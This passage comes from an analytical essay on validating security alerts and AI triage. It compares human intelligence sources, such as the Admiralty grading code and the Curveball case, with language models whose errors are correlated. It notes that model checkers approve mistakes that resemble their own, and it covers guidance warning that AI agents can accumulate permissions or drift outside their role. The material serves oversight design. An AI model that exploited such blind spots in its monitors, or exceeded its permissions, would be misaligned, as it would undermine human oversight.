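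*Gold Eagle Initiative*, a note on the launch by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, said that the system was not open to the public and that it was not yet clear how it would work. Outsiders therefore have no figures to judge it by. Anthropic at least publishes how many Glasswing findings its outside firms reviewed and confirmed. Gold Eagle could publish a similar count each month without revealing any unpatched flaws.

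The White House also wants Gold Eagle to reduce duplicate scanning. This would save money and spare maintainers some repeated reports. But the government should cut repeated scans with the same model first, because a scan with an unrelated tool can confirm a doubtful finding.

Companies may also hesitate to send the best evidence. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* reports that the Treasury had promised banks it would keep their scan results private and away from regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse that shares findings across government. The lawyer Avi Gesser warned against submitting sensitive flaws "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data". A bank could respond by describing a flaw only vaguely. It would most want to withhold the reproducer, because an attacker could use it, but validators need the reproducer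 more than any other evidence.

Some private schemes have published more of their procedure. Infosecurity Magazine describes Lightwell, a service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. When a customer reports a flaw in a particular version of an open-source package, Red Hat works out how severe it is and whether it affects that version. It then writes a fix, coordinates with the project's maintainers and signs the corrected package. Because the signature only shows who built the package, the evidence that the flaw was real comes from Red Hat's work before signing.

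The same article reports that Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, had "processed" more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July. That is slightly more than Glasswing's total of unfiltered candidates in November. Without a definition of "processed", readers can't tell how many of these flaws a person or an independent program confirmed.

The team that maintains OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told the magazine that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to about 70. A clearinghouse would reduce that load if it validated reports before forwarding them, but would add to it if it only collected them.

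### Advice on AI agents

In spring 2026, CISA and other agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) counts more than 100 recommended practices in the 28-page guidance. The practices cover the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. The guidance also warns of risks such as an agent gaining too many permissions or gradually taking on tasks outside its role.

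The agencies recommend continuous monitoring and auditing so that people can trace what an agent did. To do this, a SOC could record every search a triage agent ran, the results, and the model version. A reviewer could then see whether the agent closed an alert after finding a scheduled backup or after finding nothing.

The agencies "strongly recommend" that organisations manage agents within their existing security model. This would imply that if a junior analyst in a SOC needs permission to disconnect a server, an agent does too. But an analyst who has to approve 300 requests a day may stop reading them, so approvals are more useful if the SOC reserves them for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. Closing an alert on an important machine should also require approval, even though it looks harmless.

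The guidance is advice rather than law. The National Law Review suggests it could still help establish what counts as reasonable care, so a company that ignored it might have trouble defending itself in court after an agent caused damage.

### Why a minimum accuracy would be hard to set

The rules differ in what somebody has to show, and to whom.

| Scheme | Evidence for a claim | Accuracy of the tool behind it |
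|---|---|---|
| Automated Indicator Sharing | None needed to enter; CISA's program then looks for support | No minimum |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | Reliable evidence of an attack or attempt | No minimum |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw | No minimum |
| AI Act | Not covered | "Appropriate" for high-risk systems, which excludes most security tools |
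| Gold Eagle | Validation, by an unpublished method | None published |

If a government required security tools to have a precision of at least 90%, the detector from the first section would be illegal on an ordinary network but legal on one where half of all events were attacks, because precision depends on the base rate. A manufacturer could also raise the detector's precision by making it ignore all but the most obvious attacks.

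Requiring a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate would avoid the problem with base rates. But testers would have to stage hundreds of attacks again after each important update, and a tool could pass because its developers had trained it on the test. A more practical rule would require vendors to publish both rates and describe the test, much as the AI Act will for high-risk systems.

Judging the evidence for each claim avoids these difficulties. A log of an intruder's commands is good evidence whether a careful analyst or a mediocre model found it. This approach also lets companies use noisy tools, provided somebody checks the results before acting on or reporting them.

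But it has no equivalent protection against missed attacks. If the router company's AI tool had closed the alert at 09:01 on Monday as a faulty program on the customer's network, nobody would have asked for the log on Tuesday. The company would not have become aware of the exploitation, so the 24 hours would never have started.

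## How machine errors differ from human errors

When a tool reports an attack or a flaw, a person usually has to confirm it, as the curl maintainers and the router company's analyst did. This check is most useful if people and machines make different mistakes. Researchers have studied the mistakes of human sources, and of the people who grade them, for much longer than they have studied the mistakes of language models.

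### How officers grade and read reports

Under the Admiralty code, people grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. These are meant to be separate judgements, but in practice people mostly make one. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, summarises a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of the grades on reports in a US Army field exercise. The letter and number matched (A1, B2, C3 and so on) in 87% of the grades, and B2 alone made up about 74%. A grade that about three in four reports share hardly helps a reader choose between them.

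In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors' letter rating about one time in seven and with the instructors' number rating about half the time. Using a flow chart of simple questions made no difference.

Samet then tested how readers interpret the grades. He gave the same tasks twice, two weeks apart, to 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. In one task, the captains saw two reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp. One report had the better letter and the other had the better number. Across 100 such pairs, the captains favored the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

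In another task they estimated the probability that a report with a given grade was true. These are some of the averages:

| Information | Source A | Source C | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirmed) | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3 (possibly true) | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 (improbable) | 38% | 25% | 14% |

A step down the number scale lowered the captains' estimate of how likely a report was to be true by about 15 percentage points, and a step down the letter scale lowered it by about 7. The captains mostly agreed on the order of the grades but not on what each one meant, and for a typical grade their highest and lowest estimates were 45 points apart. A reader can therefore infer that a report graded B2 is better than one graded C3, but not how likely it is to be true. Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single probability.

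Only ten captains treated the source's letter grade and the report's number grade as unrelated, as the Army manual required. The other 27 expected a B source to come with a 2. This was reasonable because good sources are right more often, so the two grades should correlate over many reports even if an officer judges each one separately.

Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked analysts to rate the same letter-and-number grades twice and found their answers less stable when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 or E1. Kelly and colleagues repeated the exercise with 74 Canadian and British analysts but measured the change between answers with a different formula. This time the answers were least stable when the letter and number matched, so the earlier result may have come from its formula, which penalised answers near the middle of the scale.

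The wording of the question also mattered. The analysts rated an E1 report as more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but rated the A5 report as more trustworthy. Asking SOC staff whether they "trust" an alert may therefore get a different answer from asking whether the alert is true.

### Curveball

Curveball was the intelligence codename of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi who came to the attention of German intelligence at a refugee centre in 1999, as the National Security Archive recounts. He described secret mobile plants for making biological weapons. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which looked for such weapons after the 2003 invasion, he claimed that there were seven plants at six locations and that three of the plants were already in production, and he named key staff.

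Investigators found no such plants. In 2011 he admitted to the Guardian that he had made the story up (interview reprinted in Common Dreams, 2011). He said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

A source with a motive to lie can tell the truth until a lie becomes useful, so a clean record gives little protection against him. An honest engineer describing a building he last saw four years ago may still confuse it with another, and each retelling can make him surer of the wrong version.

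Curveball's story also seemed to have support, though a US presidential commission, in a passage that 911plus reproduces, concluded that the prewar assessment rested mainly on "a single human source". The Iraq Survey Group lists an Iraqi civil engineer and another source who reported transportable plants, and President Bush spoke of "three Iraqi defectors" in January 2003.

Repetition made the evidence look broader than it was. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bush cited the mobile plants in at least four speeches and statements before the war, and other world leaders repeated the charge. Someone who heard it from three governments may have heard one man's account three times. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* recounts that a CIA analyst defended the story because she had confirmed many of its details on the internet, and a colleague replied that Curveball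 had found them there too.

Even if the other informants did not copy Curveball, people who have fled the same government may share a reason to exaggerate, so sources who have never met can make the same error.

The CIA could not interview Curveball until a year after the invasion. Some officers told the commission that they had warned their superiors about him, one of them around midnight the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims to the United Nations. *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the CIA's director and his deputy said they did not recall the warnings. Under the Admiralty code, a source who had no track record and whose supporting sources might not be independent deserved an F2 at best.

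A detector has no political motives of its own, but its manufacturer has a product to sell and an attacker can feed it false data. A team that relies on a detector therefore still has to consider the motives of the people who can influence it.

### How often language models choose the same wrong answer

Unlike people, who usually spread an error by telling each other, language models can make the same error without any contact, probably because developers train them on similar text by similar methods.

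*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

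AI models from different suppliers can make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

Later tests on specialised material found similar overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. That comparison slightly favours the single model, since nobody knows in advance which model will be best. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), models sorted texts into categories. On one dataset, pairs of models shared 52% of their combined errors, compared with the 13% expected if the errors had been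 unrelated.

The 60% figure leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong, so it does not mean that a second model repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes. For triage, it is more useful to know how often both models are wrong about the same alert. Triage has only two possible verdicts, so two models that are both wrong must have given the same one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each pick the better answer in 400 pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. These figures imply that when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, and that when two models agree, they are right about 95% of the time. If their errors were independent, those percentages would be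 8% and over 99%.

Hossain and colleagues also convert a panel of n models into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors. The three models above are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent models. Five smaller models, each run with two styles of prompt, gave ten sets of verdicts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten sets were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it can't by itself give the accuracy of a majority vote.

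People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less than models' errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models' errors in forecasting events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap may be exaggerated. Almost every forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so the correlation depends partly on the questions, and a fair comparison needs people and models to answer the same ones.

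### Whether stronger models err more alike

Most of the evidence suggests that different AI models tend to make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and similar errors among 130 models, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Their measure is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement assumes that the models err independently.

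In the 2026 test by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation was 0.56 among the three leading models and 0.20 among five smaller ones on the same pairs. On another dataset, about safe and unsafe answers, the leading models had a correlation of 0.60 and the smaller ones 0.29. But three Gemini models, also stronger than the small ones, had a correlation of only 0.32 on that dataset.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a clearer exception. The two best models, from the Claude and Gemini families, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while most of the weaker ones failed in very similar ways. This one pair shows that strong models can err differently, but it is too little evidence to conclude that they usually do.

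Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. Suppose 3% of the labels in a test are wrong. Three models that score 92% and otherwise make independent mistakes would still have an error correlation of about 0.3, because they would all be marked wrong on the mislabelled questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

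Wrong labels don't explain all the error that models share, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked its answer key for numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of the questions as doubtful. Removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

Stronger models probably share more of their remaining errors, though the size of the effect is uncertain. They can still be better sources, because three models with few errors, most of them shared, can be more accurate together than ten models with many unrelated errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent models to 3.8. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly below the 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

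The security evidence is older and more favourable to combining models. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that different models caught different flaws, as did versions of one model saved at different stages of training. Zibaeirad (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, reports that combining models made flaw detection 10% to 12% more accurate than the average single model, though a comparison with the best single model would be more useful to a buyer. Requiring more models to agree reduced false positives but increased the number of missed flaws.

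A security team that wants two different models could start with a method from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). The method compresses two models' answers together, as if making a zip file, and measures how much space their shared patterns save. Among 38 models, the pairs that shared the least by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that shared the most. The relationship is too loose for this method to replace a direct count of shared errors on the team's own alerts.

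### When one model checks another

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for each model's actual accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

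If two models share a misconception, one will accept the other's wrong answer as correct when grading it, even without a bias toward its own brand. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similar result for models that take advice. When advisers have equal error rates, the model adopts more of the errors it already finds plausible.

In a security operations center (SOC), a model that rechecks alerts another model has closed will tend to approve the mistakes it would have made itself. To measure how often this happens, the SOC can test both models separately on the same staged attacks and count how many of the first model's misses the second repeats.

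### Five comparisons with human sources

A faulty detector can make the same mistake in every organisation that installs it, as in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. A human error can also spread widely, as the informant Curveball's false claims did, but it has to pass from person to person and often leaves a trail that investigators can trace. Copies of a program can make the same error without any contact with each other, which is the closest machine errors come to differing in kind from human ones.

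A model can give different answers when it is run repeatedly on the same alert. People are inconsistent too, and about a third of the captains' answers in one of Samet's tasks failed to match their answers in another. The difference is one of degree, and here it favours the machine because a SOC can run a model 50 times on one alert, whereas an informant remembers what he said last time. But repetition removes only random variation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, repeated runs scattered independently around each model's usual answer, while the usual answers of different models were often wrong in the same direction. Even repeated runs may share errors if they share a prompt. Ali (2026) found this in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* when every question came with the same worked examples. Scores on threat reports can also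 stay steady while individual answers change.

A language model can write a false paragraph as fluently as a true one, while a human informant who knows nothing about a factory usually has trouble describing it for an hour. This is a difference of degree, since practised liars are also fluent, and the informant known as Curveball supplied plenty of detail. The comparison doesn't apply to older detectors, which send only a rule's name and a few fields.

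AI systems and people can both be confident and wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added misleading details to a graduate economics exam and separately asked models how hard each problem was. The details hurt the models' performance most on the problems they rated easy. Except on the very hardest problems, the ratings were barely related to the models' success. A security team can use thousands of checked alerts to correct a model's stated confidence, at least until the next update, but few human informants make enough checkable claims for that.

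People and machines both do worse on cases unlike those they learned from. *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* (2025) cites earlier research in which flaw detectors struggled with rare types of flaw and unfamiliar code. People and machines differ more in which cases are hard for them. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed the word "illicit" 98% of the time, while 84% of people found it. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model will handle an alert correctly just because the alert looks easy to her.

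### Trusting a warning too much or too little

People who check a machine make errors of their own, and the machine's record affects those errors. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students a reliable but imperfect computer aid in a simulated flight task. Students without the aid monitored the instruments better. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce and followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

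Frequent false alarms lead people to respond to fewer alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) used alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded about as often as the alarms were true. If an analyst did the same with a detector whose alerts were right 1% of the time, she would open one alert in a hundred. Unless she could tell which alerts were real, she would miss 99% of the attacks the detector had caught.

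Both experiments used simulated tasks rather than SOC work. Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking the Human* (2018) used a task closer to security, in which participants handled email for a fictitious organisation. The rarer the malicious messages were, the less likely participants were to recognise one. This is a problem for anyone who rechecks alerts that a model has closed, because a good model leaves very few attacks among them. A SOC could mix staged attacks into the recheck queue to keep reviewers attentive and measure how many attacks they miss.

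### When a human check is independent

How a person reached her verdict determines whether her approval is independent corroboration, though managers often treat it that way. Suppose a model has closed 1,000 alerts, 10 of which are attacks, and an analyst rechecks them all. The figures below are invented and assume that she wrongly reopens 5% of the harmless alerts when she works from scratch, 1% when she sees the model's verdict first, and none when the log is incomplete.

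| How she checks | Attacks she finds, of 10 | Likelihood ratio of her "harmless" verdict | Attacks among alerts that both call harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs her own searches before seeing the model's verdict | 8 | 4.75 | 1 in 470 |
| Sees the verdict first, then looks for problems | 4 | 1.65 | 1 in 160 |
| Reads the same incomplete log as the model | 0 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the reviewer's approval adds nothing, however careful she is. If the log lacks the attacker's commands, hiding the model's verdict from her won't help. She needs another source, such as the firewall's records or a call to the account's owner.

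A person who checks an alert using separate data, without seeing the AI's verdict, may still fail on the same cases as the AI. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared vision models with people on tests of how they group shapes. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to fail on the images that people found hard, with a correlation of 0.81. Some leading models' errors overlapped with people's errors more than two people's errors overlapped with each other on average. Visual grouping is very different from reading logs, and the word puzzles gave nearly the opposite result, so the overlap has to be measured for each kind of task.

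A human check is still often the best available. A person can phone the supplier, knows that the finance team works late in March, and may notice that a question makes no sense. Her advantage comes mostly from information the model doesn't have, so she loses it if she uses only the model's summary.

### Showing the model's explanation

Experiments have found that explanations can help a reader find a model's mistakes or lead her to accept them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI system's help, and explanations reduced their acceptance of wrong answers when the explanations made a hard maze much easier to check.

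These results are compatible if an explanation's value depends on how much work it saves the person checking it. Project Ire's reports name functions that an analyst can open and read. An explanation such as "this resembles routine backup activity" may sound just as convincing, but it gives the analyst nothing to open. A plausible explanation also doesn't show how the model reached its verdict. CrowdStrike's model, for example, wrote some of its training explanations after researchers had given it the answer.

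The SOC should probably show the analyst the model's explanation only after she has recorded her own verdict from the raw data. She then reads the explanation and can change her verdict. If the SOC keeps both verdicts, it can count how often she corrected a mistake after reading the explanation and how often she abandoned a right answer. This takes too long for every alert, but a few hundred staged or already settled cases would be enough to decide whether to show explanations from the start.
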